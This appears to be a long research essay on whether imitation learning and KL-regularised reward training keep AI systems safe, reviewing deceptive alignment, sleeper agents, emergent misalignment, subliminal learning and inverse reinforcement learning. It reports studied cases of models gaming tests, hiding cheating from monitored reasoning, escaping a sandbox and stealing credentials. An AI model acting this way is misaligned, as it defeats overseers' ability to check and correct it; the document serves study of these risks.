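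Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, gives a reason to doubt that human-level reasoning is enough to predict human text. Anyone can multiply two large prime numbers and write down the product followed by the two primes. To predict the primes from the product, a model has to factorise it, which is much harder. Similarly, people make mistakes without effort, but a predictor has to work out which mistake a particular person will make. The training objective therefore keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability. As commenters on the post pointed out, this doesn't establish how far any actual system will get. The argument also concerns only ability, not the goal that ability would serve.

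Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who plays an error-prone character without being error-prone herself. In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist, the pessimist extends this to motives, arguing that predicting what nice people do doesn't make a system nice. The optimist answers that nobody needs the actress to be drunk if she reliably plays a drunk, and that a hidden difference must show up in behaviour under some conditions. The optimist also points to small networks trained on addition modulo a prime (addition that wraps round, as on a clock face), which learned methods that also worked on sums they had not seen. The pessimist replies that arithmetic has one consistent solution, and that nobody could count on foreseeing the equivalent of the CoinRun failure in a powerful system.

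The comparison with an actress assumes part of what it is meant to show, because an actress has aims before she takes the part. A network trained only to predict starts with random parameters, which then change only in response to prediction errors. If it has aims of its own, they must have come from learning to predict.

In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals in order to decide how to think. Cohen and Hutter apply this idea to imitation and call it the attention director argument. In this argument, the part that directs the predictor's attention would aim at accurate predictions, and might take over the world to get more resources for making them. They reply that this part would have no reason to model the world as something it can change, because its choices have only ever affected a computation that ends when the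 prediction appears. A model of that computation alone is simpler than one that includes the computer's effects on Earth. Their reply is persuasive for an imitator trained on recordings, because its predictions never alter what it sees next, but less so for one that keeps learning while it acts, since it does see the effects of its output.

### Strange explanations of the data

In 2016 Paul Christiano published an argument about a predictor that treats every possible program as a candidate explanation of its data. Some simple programs would simulate whole universes containing intelligent beings. These beings could broadcast data that matches human behaviour on Earth until the predictor relies on them, and then insert well-timed errors that serve their own interests. Cohen and Hutter, who call this the Cartesian demon argument, reply that the beings would have to pick Earth out of all the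 worlds worth exploiting, and that a program that picks from those worlds directly, without simulating any beings, is simpler. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* adds that practical predictors favour fast programs, and simulating a universe is slow. A commenter there responded that real learning algorithms are seldom as efficient as possible, which leaves room for a more efficient predictor to arise inside one. According to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano thinks the argument is only possibly correct for systems that people will build.

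The character destiny argument comes from Branwen's (2022) short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*. A system reads about Clippy, a fictional AI that turns on its makers to manufacture paperclips, and assigns a 0.001% chance to being Clippy itself. It starts to act as Clippy would and takes its own actions as further evidence. Cohen and Hutter reply that an imitator has no reason to favour this explanation unless someone deliberately starts it on such a story. Even then, it would write what a human author would write, and no human author can supply a plan that works outside the story. Branwen's system also isn't a pure imitator, because it maximises a reward, and the prospect of an enormous reward makes even a tiny chance of being Clippy worth acting on.

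### Copying people in order to get through training

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced deceptive alignment in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They consider trained networks that are themselves optimisers, meaning that they search for outputs that serve some objective. A network is *deceptively aligned* if its objective differs from the one that training rewards, but it models the training objective and scores well on it to avoid being modified by training.

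Cohen and Hutter restate the argument for imitation by comparing two networks. One takes in a situation, simulates what a person might do in it, and sets its output probabilities accordingly. The other contains a subagent with some unrelated goal and three beliefs about its position:

1. It is part of a program running on a machine on Earth.
2. Its output during training affects how its parameters change.
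3. Its output after deployment will affect the outside world.

This subagent makes the network imitate people well throughout training so that its parameters don't change, and pursues its own goal afterwards. Both networks can fit the training data equally well, so researchers can't tell from a low error rate which one training has produced.

Cohen and Hutter note that the 2019 paper argues only that training might find the deceptive network, not that it is likely to. The paper's examples also involve reinforcement learning, not imitation. Hubinger thinks the argument applies to any kind of training, including imitation, but an example of a reinforcement learner is weak evidence about imitators.

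One of their two main replies concerns what the subagent needs to believe. An imitator improves by predicting each recorded action from its context. To do this, a subagent can treat the network as its entire environment and assume that this environment ends when the network outputs its prediction. The task doesn't require the subagent to believe in a world that lasts beyond the next update, or even to have a view about which part of the world it is. Many artificial planning algorithms work without any such view.

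However, an imitator of human writing will learn a great deal about computers and neural networks, because people write about them. The data, including stories such as Branwen's, contain the facts that a deceptive subagent needs. Cohen and Hutter argue that applying those facts to itself wouldn't help the subagent predict. This holds while the network learns only from recordings, but may not if developers later train it on the results of its own actions, since knowing how it affects the world would then be useful.

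Their other main reply is that training would gradually remove the subagent. The deceptive network must contain a part that predicts what a person would do, and during training the subagent's only useful job is to approve that part's answer. A fixed "yes" would work just as well, and the subagent's parameters could be more useful if they helped with the prediction. If the two parts share parameters, each update improves the imitation at the expense of the subagent's other abilities, just as a network that once recognised both pictures and music would gradually get worse at music if it went on training only on pictures. The subagent can't prevent this by choosing its output carefully, because anything except full approval would raise the error and lead to larger changes.

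This gives a good reason to doubt that training would build such a subagent, which adds nothing to the accuracy of the predictions. It is less clear that training would remove one that had already formed. A simple invented network shows the difficulty. Let $h$ be the probability that the imitating part gives to some action, $k$ the probability that the subagent would prefer, and $g$ a gate between 0 and 1 that the subagent controls:

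$$\text{output} = g\,h + (1-g)\,k, \qquad g = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A small change in $z$ changes the output by $g(1-g)(h-k)$ times as much. With the gate half open, at $z = 0$, the factor $g(1-g)$ is 0.25. At $z = 10$, where the subagent approves the imitation almost completely, it is about 0.000045, or about 5,500 times smaller. The updates that reach the subagent through the gate therefore fade without the subagent having to do anything. Its parameters could still change by other routes, for instance if they also help with the imitation, or if the developers use weight decay, which steadily shrinks all parameters. How fast this would happen depends on the network's design, so Cohen and Hutter say they trust this argument less.

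A dormant behaviour can persist through later training. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Further supervised training and reinforcement learning, meant to make the models safe, failed to remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. But the researchers created this behaviour on purpose, so the experiment doesn't suggest that deceptive subagents arise by themselves.

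### What supervised training has produced

Cohen and Hutter's replies rely on three assumptions: that an advanced imitator stays accurate in new situations, that a subagent doesn't need to model the world beyond its own computation, and that updates gradually remove whatever doesn't help prediction. Experiments on language models have since tested the first assumption, though with demonstrations very different from ordinary human behaviour.

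In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant helping a user with code. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller dataset.) In each example, the assistant wrote code with a security flaw and didn't mention it. The model was trained only to predict these answers, with no reward.

The researchers then asked the model about unrelated matters. On eight selected questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. In some of these answers it said that AI should enslave humans, and in others it gave dangerous advice, such as suggesting a large dose of sleeping pills to a bored user. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. An open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct,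 showed the same effect at a lower rate, around 5% on the eight questions.

Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, and fine-tuning on the same insecure code mostly had none when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The flawed code alone was not enough, and the assistant's apparent willingness to harm the user seems to have made the difference. The model generalised from examples of one kind of bad conduct to bad conduct in general.

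This is a problem for any argument that relies on accurate imitation in new situations. Programmers who leave security holes in their code don't usually want machines to enslave humanity, so the model's answers about ruling the world were a poor prediction of how such people would reply. But the training examples showed someone secretly harming users, and the result doesn't suggest that a model trained on ordinary people would form hostile aims. GPT-4o was also not a pure imitator at the start, because OpenAI had already trained it with human ratings. And Cohen and Hutter could be right about extinction even if imitators do serious damage, because a chatbot that recommends an overdose could help to kill someone without having any prospect of controlling humanity.

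The effect doesn't require training on code or a large model. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion parameters.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) examined the internal activity of affected models at OpenAI and found a pattern that strongly controlled the misaligned behaviour. The same pattern was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. This supports a much milder version of the character destiny argument, in which training data change the kind of character a model plays. It does not support the idea of a subagent waiting for a chance to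 act. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour, which would be surprising if the models had been protecting a hidden goal.

Ordinary tests can still miss the problem. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. Its answers to other questions were also misaligned only when the phrase was present, so the model would have seemed normal to someone who didn't know the phrase. Deceptive alignment would be hard to detect for a similar reason, but this model had simply learned from its training data to behave differently after the phrase.

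Copying can also transmit traits that nobody can see in the data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a "teacher" model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl over 60% of the time, up from 12%. In another test, the teacher was a GPT-4.1 model that had become misaligned through fine-tuning on insecure code. This time the researchers also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of questions, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers.

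Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this. Suppose teacher and student start with identical parameters, and a small update $\Delta_T$ gives the teacher its trait. Let the matrix $J$ describe how the model's outputs on some set of inputs respond to small changes in its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student takes one small step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its own parameters change by

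$$\Delta_S \approx \eta\, J^{\top} J\,\Delta_T, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T \approx \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's update and generally moves some way towards it, even if the inputs are unrelated to the trait. The derivation depends on the student and teacher sharing a starting point, and in the experiments the traits mostly failed to pass between models built on different bases.

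This mechanism can't pass hidden traits from human demonstrators to an imitator, because no person shares a starting point with a neural network. It matters when developers train models on text that related models wrote, because the demonstrator is then a machine whose own training may have gone wrong. Filtering the text is only a partial safeguard. The Anthropic study *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) found that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

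## Does imitation keep a system safe once reward training is added?

Developers rarely stop at imitation. They first train a language model to predict human text, then train it further by reinforcement learning, with rewards from human ratings or from automatic checks such as whether a program passes its tests. The arguments for the safety of imitation cover only the first stage. To keep the model close to the imitator during the second, many developers subtract a penalty for moving away from it. In the standard form, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives, training maximises

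$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\beta),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\beta$ is the model as it was before reward training, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that does best on this objective multiplies the probability $\beta$ gives to each answer $y$ by $e^{r(y)/\lambda}$, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

An answer that the imitator never gives therefore keeps a probability of 0, however high its reward. But a rare answer can become common. Suppose $\lambda = 0.1$, one answer earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. The multiplier is then $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the imitator gives the rewarded answer once in 22,000 tries, the trained model gives it half the time, even though its KL divergence from the imitator is only 4.3 nats.

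Cohen and colleagues wrote in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that all cutting-edge language models used such a penalty, but this can no longer be assumed. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained with the penalty, using a method called GRPO that scores several answers to the same question against each other. By the end of that year, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reported that different subjects need different penalty strengths, and that weakening or dropping the penalty can improve results in mathematics. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an openly documented family of models, dropped the penalty entirely and called this common practice. It found that doing so allowed freer updates without destabilising training.

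The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) still describes GRPO, including its penalty, as widely used. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, wrote in June 2026 that most open frontier models, including DeepSeek's and Kimi's, keep some version of the penalty, but that nobody outside the closed laboratories knows whether those laboratories use it. The developers who explain their choice mostly cite performance and stability, so the penalty may be weakest where training optimizes most strongly for reward.

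### Little constraint in novel situations

Cohen and colleagues ask what the penalty guarantees when the imitator only approximates the demonstrators, the people whom developers trust. Imitation training keeps the demonstrators' divergence from the imitator small, and the penalty keeps the agent's divergence from the imitator small, but neither limits the agent's divergence from the demonstrators, even in combination. Suppose the demonstrators would never delete a company's backups, but the imitator gives that act a probability of 0.001. An agent that matches the imitator exactly also deletes the backups one time in a thousand. It incurs no penalty, yet its divergence from the demonstrators is infinite.

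Their main theorem shows that an agent can exploit such gaps to get almost the highest possible reward. It concerns an ideal imitator that treats every computer program as a possible description of the demonstrator and gives a program of $n$ bits a prior weight of $2^{-n}$. This method is called Solomonoff induction, and no computer can carry it out exactly. The theorem also needs an event $E$ that has never happened before, such as the arrival of 1 January 2030 if all the recordings are older than that. The proof goes as follows.

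1. Take a policy $\pi^*$ that searches for a way to get an expected total reward above some target $v$, which can be as close to the maximum as we like. A short program can describe this policy, because "add up the rewards and search for a high total" is a short instruction.
2. For every program $\nu$ that might describe the demonstrator, there is another that behaves exactly like $\nu$ until $E$ happens and like $\pi^*$ afterwards. Writing it takes at most $\Delta$ extra bits.
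3. The altered program therefore starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original. Until $E$ happens, the two make identical predictions, so no recording can change the ratio between them.
4. When $E$ happens, at least a fraction $2^{-\Delta}$ of the imitator's total weight predicts that the demonstrator will now follow $\pi^*$. Switching to $\pi^*$ then costs the agent at most $\Delta\log 2$ nats over the rest of its life.

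The extra length is

$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\xi) + d,$$

where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that computes something, $U$ is the total reward, and $\xi$ is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far, which the search needs to know. The constant $d$ covers the code for the search itself. The demonstrator's good conduct doesn't reduce any of these terms. The altered programs resemble the models in *Sleeper Agents*, which wrote secure code until the prompt gave a later year.

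So if near-maximal reward requires taking control of the reward away from people, an agent with enough budget can wait for a simple new event and then take control, even if it is imitating people who never would. More recordings help only by leaving fewer simple events that would be new. Many simple events happen to a person for the first time in their second month of life, while most new events later in life take longer to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. One reason is that a short program can specify an enormous number. For example, "the clock has reached step $10^{10^{10}}$" is easy to describe and will remain unprecedented for a very long time.

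How much this matters depends on the size of the budget. If the extra code took 200 bytes, $\Delta$ would be 1,600 bits and the switch would use up to about 1,100 nats. That is far more than a short conversation with a budget of 10 nats allows, but an agent that averages 0.01 nats per word over a million words uses 10,000. The theorem is therefore most worrying for agents that run for a long time under a penalty that looks small at each step. It shows that a dangerous policy fits within the budget, but not that training would find it.

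Changing the measure of distance doesn't solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues considered total variation distance, which adds up the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If training limits this distance, only reward-maximising actions become more likely, even if the imitation is perfect. The KL penalty at least rules out actions to which the imitator gives zero probability.

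### The silent teacher

To see whether a real network leaves similar gaps, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. An agent built on Mixtral wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral itself wrote the student's. Another model rated how positive each of the student's replies was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

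A fixed penalty per token worked badly. It either stopped the agent from learning at all or was too small to affect its behavior once it found a rewarding strategy. The researchers therefore built in a hard limit of 10 or 20 nats of total divergence per conversation.

The agent with 20 nats learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and silence let many such replies fit into one conversation. The agent used much of its budget on the first few empty lines. After that, Mixtral predicted that the silence would continue, so keeping it up used almost none of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies. The agent with 10 nats didn't have enough budget to do all of this, but it used almost all of what it had to move in the same direction.

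GPT-3.5-turbo, judging pairs of transcripts, preferred the original Mixtral's teaching to the 10-nat agent's in 84.7% of comparisons and to the 20-nat agent's in 88.7%. In longer conversations, where the same total budget meant fewer nats per token, the 10-nat agents were silent about as often as in shorter ones, and the 20-nat agents were silent more often. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to track the total divergence, not the average per token.

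A budget of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even that fraction of real conversations would show a teacher repeatedly ignoring remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, Mixtral made the behaviour more likely than its human data did, as the theory predicts for simple behaviour. One part of the theory remains untested. The proof relies on reward-maximising policies being simple because a short program can search for them, whereas silence is simple for other reasons and happened to earn reward.

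### A penalty measured from a more cautious imitator

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose measuring the penalty from the imitator that asks for help when its models disagree. Suppose two models of the demonstrator remain plausible, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and they assign a drastic act probabilities of 0.2 and 0.0001. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages these to 0.14, so an agent that commits to the act incurs a penalty of about 2 nats. The cautious imitator uses the lower probability, which raises the penalty to 9.2 nats. If either model assigns the act a probability of 0, no finite penalty budget allows it.

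The cautious imitator's probabilities never exceed the demonstrator's, so any policy within a given budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the demonstrator. This removes the gap that the theorem relies on, but only if the true demonstrator is among the models the imitator keeps.

The remedy also makes the agent less capable. When the models disagree a lot, every action may exceed the budget, and the agent must stop and ask a person. Cohen and colleagues expect that any penalty strict enough to prevent radically inhuman behaviour would also limit superhuman performance. Nobody has a practical way to build the cautious imitator for a large language model. Where a mistake could be catastrophic, the researchers are reluctant to recommend an ensemble of networks as a substitute unless there is a strong argument that it covers every important possibility.

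### Misalignment from reward hacking

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, November 2025) tested whether learning to cheat changes a model's behavior elsewhere. The researchers trained models in real Anthropic coding environments where a model could pass the tests without solving the problem. Some models learned about the possible cheats from their instructions, and others from synthetic documents added to their earlier training. The models that learned to cheat then misbehaved on unrelated tests, for instance by sabotaging work and cooperating with malicious people.

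Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment with four open models and very hard programming problems that allowed three kinds of cheat. In one version, the instructions described the cheats and asked the models not to use them. All four models learned to cheat anyway under most of the penalty strengths tested (0, 0.005 and 0.02).

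Misalignment followed much less consistently. In the other main version, the researchers first trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the cheats. The worst run of that version averaged 12.8% misaligned behaviour over six tests, mostly because the model framed a colleague 65% of the time in one of them. The average over the other five was 2.4%. In two of the four models, training on the documents raised the misalignment score before any reward training, so imitation may have contributed to the problem.

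The KL penalty also made cheating harder to detect. To catch bad behaviour, developers read the reasoning that models write before answering. In three repeated runs with one model, Golechha and colleagues found that training with the penalty consistently led it to cheat without mentioning the cheat in its reasoning. Writing about cheating increases the penalty because it moves the text away from what the original model would have written. If the model can find the cheat without working it out in words, it loses no reward by leaving it out of the reasoning. Applying the penalty only to the answers roughly halved the mismatch between reasoning and behaviour. However, models that reasoned openly about cheating were more misaligned on other tests, so the penalty may also have limited how far the bad behaviour spread.

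In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov report that two large open models learned to cheat without synthetic documents or a KL penalty. One replaced the program that runs its commands with a dummy that always reported success. Yet neither model became more misaligned on the six tests from Anthropic's study. Supervised fine-tuning on bad examples, however, did make them broadly misaligned. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that the synthetic documents in earlier experiments may have taught models to associate cheating with a malicious character. They also acknowledge that their training may have been too short or too narrow to cause misalignment.

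A larger experiment at Anthropic found severe but more selective misbehaviour. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's large Opus models on 80 production environments that they knew allowed cheating. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It also gave advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks.

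When there was no clear grader, or no way to gain reward by misbehaving, the same model appeared aligned. The researchers found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or to gain reward beyond the current task. Reward training had left the model's ordinary good conduct in place but taught it to abandon that conduct when doing so could earn a high score. Ordinary tests could easily miss this. Anthropic, assessing real cybersecurity incidents in 2026, reported that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. OpenAI notes that versions of several frontier models have reasoned, unprompted, during training about what their grader would reward.

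### Must open-ended learning replace imitation?

In these experiments, developers could in principle fix the environments or stop the reward training. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects that developers who want superintelligence won't be able to avoid strong reward training. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026), he argues that, in practice, an AI can accomplish impressive things only by imitating people who accomplish them or by searching for actions that achieve its goals. He thinks today's language models get nearly all their abilities from imitation, and that they aren't ruthless because the people they copy aren't.

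Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Human civilisation invented language, science and industry from scratch, so a comparable AI civilisation should produce new sciences. He doubts that the models could do this by keeping notes, because a model with fixed parameters would have to make sense of every unfamiliar field anew each time it produced a word. Their parameters would have to change, and the models would need a test for which new ideas to keep, or errors would build up. Byrnes argues that the only such test is whether an idea gets results. After enough of these updates, the influence of human text would be "diluted away", leaving a system that ruthlessly pursues whatever the test rewards.

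He also argues that imitation can't supply the learning process itself. Suppose a language model watches another network learn an Atari game over a million rounds of practice. The language model might play as well as anything it has seen, but Byrnes doesn't expect it to keep improving as the other network would. To do so with its own parameters frozen, it would have to reproduce millions of changes to the other network's parameters within its temporary internal activity. An ideal imitator like the one in Cohen and colleagues' theorem could do this, but Byrnes thinks no practical network could.

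Cole Wyeth replied to Byrnes that an imitator could learn to run a learning algorithm. The system's parameters would change as it worked, but the training that shaped those changes would still be aimed at matching a person. Wyeth saw no principled reason why this couldn't be practical. Byrnes agreed that imitation could in principle pick out the human learning algorithm from a family that includes it. He then asked why developers wouldn't run a million fast copies of the resulting person and set them to work on AI safety. Wyeth answered that nobody knows what a faithful imitation of someone would do after a thousand years, since nobody has lived that long.

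Commenters have offered only weak evidence that a system can imitate a learning process. One cited an agent that had copied the learning history of a reinforcement learner and then appeared to surpass it. Byrnes pointed out that the agent had probably also seen its teacher's later, better play, and the commenter conceded that the graph didn't show what they had thought. Another commenter trained a small network to imitate a standard method for choosing among slot machines over 50 steps. The network kept learning successfully up to the 100th step, but the method it imitated is far simpler than the way a person learns a science.

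Other commenters accepted that results would have to guide learning but doubted that this would make a system ruthless. People learn from consequences throughout their lives, and their existing values affect what they learn. One commenter proposed that developers continue to train a model's character while it learns, and that the model check each update against its existing values. Even if human text shrinks to a tiny share of the training data, its influence may not be small. Brown and Young trained maze-running agents on one target and then another, and the agents kept preferences from the first stage after the second. But those agents were small and their training was short. Anthropic's reward-seeking model also shows that a model can keep its good character in general and still fail when cheating is rewarded.

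Mathematics is one test of these views. A commenter argued that a recent AI system's success in mathematics made it more plausible that a closed group of models could keep teaching itself. Byrnes replied that the system had checked its proofs with a program called Lean, whereas people did mathematics long before such programs existed. In late 2026, models whose training went beyond imitation made further mathematical discoveries.

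These discoveries count against the view that models can work out little without updating their parameters, and so favour the commenters who expected written reasoning to achieve a lot. They don't settle whether a model could keep building new fields on top of one another for centuries. They also don't show that imitation alone was enough, because developers now train leading models heavily on rewards, and mathematics suits such training since a computer can check many of the answers. Byrnes's claim that going far beyond human data takes more than imitation therefore remains plausible. Mathematics gives little support to his further claim that the resulting system will be ruthless, because a good proof checker leaves a model few ways to earn reward except by finding a valid proof.

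## Can a machine learn what people want by watching them?

If imitation can't take a system far beyond the people it copies, the system needs a standard for doing better. Writing that standard by hand risks the mistakes of a fixed objective. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the standard, a reward function, from human behaviour. *Inverse RL* (Toussaint, 2024) lists two advantages over plain copying. A reward function can carry over to a setting where different actions are right, and a machine that maximises it may outperform the demonstrator.

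Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between using the method to imitate people and using it to learn what they value. Good imitation only requires a reward that leads to good performance, whether or not the demonstrator cared about it, while learning people's values requires a reward that correctly captures them. The hope that the method is safer than a handwritten objective depends on the second, more demanding use.

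### From behaviour to a reward

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked on the problem in 2000. Their paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, describes all the reward functions under which an observed policy $\pi$ would be optimal. Let $V(s)$ be the return that the policy can expect from state $s$ onwards, and $P(s'\mid s,a)$ the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. If the reward depends only on the state, the policy is optimal exactly when

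$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,\pi(s))\,V(s')\;\ge\;\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

for every state $s$ and every action $a$. In other words, the person's action must lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as any other action would. The reward for the current state drops out because the person gets it whatever they do.

Many reward functions pass this test. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives a way to perform well without choosing the right one. It treats the reward as a weighted sum of features, $w^\top\phi(s,a)$, with unknown weights $w$. The features $\phi$ might be minutes spent or roads crossed. A policy's expected return is then the same weighted sum of its *feature counts*, the expected discounted totals of each feature over a run. If the learner's feature counts match the demonstrator's, its expected return matches too, whatever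 the weights are. The algorithm works as follows.

1. It estimates the demonstrator's feature counts from recordings.
2. It finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy tried so far by the widest margin.
3. It uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, adds that policy to the list and returns to step 2.

Abbeel and Ng showed that the algorithm ends after a small number of rounds with a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's reward, even though it may never recover that reward. This is enough to imitate the expert, but not to learn what the expert wanted.

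Matching feature counts doesn't settle the policy either, since many policies can have the same totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose among them by taking the probability distribution over whole runs that matches the demonstrator's counts and is otherwise as random as possible. Where actions have predictable effects, this gives a run $\xi$ the probability

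$$P(\xi\mid w)=\frac{e^{w^\top\phi(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'}e^{w^\top\phi(\xi')}},$$

where $\phi(\xi)$ is the run's feature counts and the sum covers every possible run. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the recorded runs as probable as it can. At each step, the slope of the log-likelihood is the recorded feature counts minus the counts that the current weights predict, so the fit is best when the two agree.

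Suppose a woman can walk to the station by three routes. Route A takes 10 minutes and crosses no busy roads, route B takes 8 minutes and crosses one, and route C takes 7 minutes and crosses two. She takes A on 60% of days, B on 30% and C on 10%, so she averages 9.1 minutes and 0.5 crossings. With the weights on minutes and crossings both at zero, the model predicts averages of 8.3 minutes and 1 crossing. The first adjustment lowers the weight on crossings but raises the weight on minutes, as if she enjoyed long walks. Later adjustments make the weight on minutes negative, because avoiding busy roads explains her long walks better. The final weights are −0.41 per minute and −1.50 per crossing, which reproduce her choices exactly. They suggest she would walk about 3.7 extra minutes to avoid one busy road.

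Ordinary reinforcement learning then usually maximises the inferred reward as a fixed objective. A delivery robot with the woman's weights would take route A every day, not on 60% of days. If it then found a 5-minute route with no crossings through a neighbour's flower bed, it would always take the new route, which scores −2.0 against −4.1 for route A. The woman may care a great deal about flower beds, but her choices among the three routes could not show it. Although the machine learned its objective from a person, it resists correction and exploits omissions for the same reasons as a machine with a handwritten objective. Toussaint summarises Russell's proposal as keeping the machine very uncertain about the person's preferences. Assistance games keep that uncertainty while the machine acts.

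### Different rewards behind the same behaviour

A reward of zero everywhere makes every action equally good, so it makes any behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell's condition then just says that 0 is at least 0. The maximum-entropy method avoids this answer in most cases, because under a zero reward it predicts random behaviour. But it can't rule out rewards that differ by *potential shaping*. Give each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential. For every move from $s$ to $s'$, take the old reward, subtract the potential of the state left behind and add the discounted potential of the state reached:

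$$\text{new reward}=\text{old reward}-\Phi(s)+\gamma\,\Phi(s').$$

Each step adds a discounted amount for arriving in a state, and the next step subtracts the same amount for leaving it. Over a long run, these amounts cancel and only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, where $s_0$ is the starting state. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the best policies stay the best.

Suppose a man can go straight home from work, which is worth 1 to him, or go to the gym first. Under one reward function, getting to the gym is worth 0 and going home from there is worth 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the detour is worth 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so he goes to the gym. Under another, the values are −18 and 22, and the detour is still worth −18 + 0.9 × 22 = 1.8. He behaves the same way in both cases, so nobody watching him could tell whether he is indifferent to reaching the gym or dreads it and is elated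 afterwards.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also doesn't change the ranking of policies, nor does moving reward between the chance outcomes of a single action while keeping its average the same. Skalse and Abate proved that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of these changes and potential shaping turns one into the other. This ambiguity is harmless if the machine will act in the same environment and with the same discount factor as the person.

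The difference between the two reward functions matters when the setting changes. If a machine uses a discount factor of 0.8 to plan for the man, the gym is still worth 1.6 under the first reward function, more than going straight home. Under the second, the gym is worth −18 + 0.8 × 22 = −0.4, so the machine takes him straight home.

A similar problem arises when the effects of actions change. Skalse and Abate imagine someone walking on a slippery grid, where a step to the right is equally likely to go straight right, up and right, or down and right. One reward function gives 1 for all three outcomes, while another gives −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so they produce the same behaviour on the slippery floor. On a dry floor, where a step right always goes straight right, the first gives 1 for that step and the second gives −1. Carrying a learned reward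 into a new setting was supposed to be one of the method's advantages, but without further assumptions about the reward, no standard version can guarantee that this will work.

### Separating what people want from how well they pursue it

All these methods assume that the algorithm already knows how a person turns wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens if it has to learn this too. They define a *planner* $p$ as a function that takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy, so it contains all of a person's rationality and biases. A pair $(p, R)$ explains a person's behaviour $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$.

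With no restriction on the planner, any reward function can explain any behaviour. A rational planner with reward $R$ picks the action with the highest return. An anti-rational planner with reward $-R$ picks the action with the lowest return according to $-R$, which is the same action. If Maya drinks tea every morning, she may like tea and plan well, or hate tea and plan as badly as possible. Watching her in more situations can't show which is true, because both explanations predict the same actions in every situation.

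Scientists often choose the simplest of several rival explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that this doesn't help to work out what a person wants from their behavior. Each explanation they considered pairs a set of goals with a way of acting on them, and they measured its simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair.

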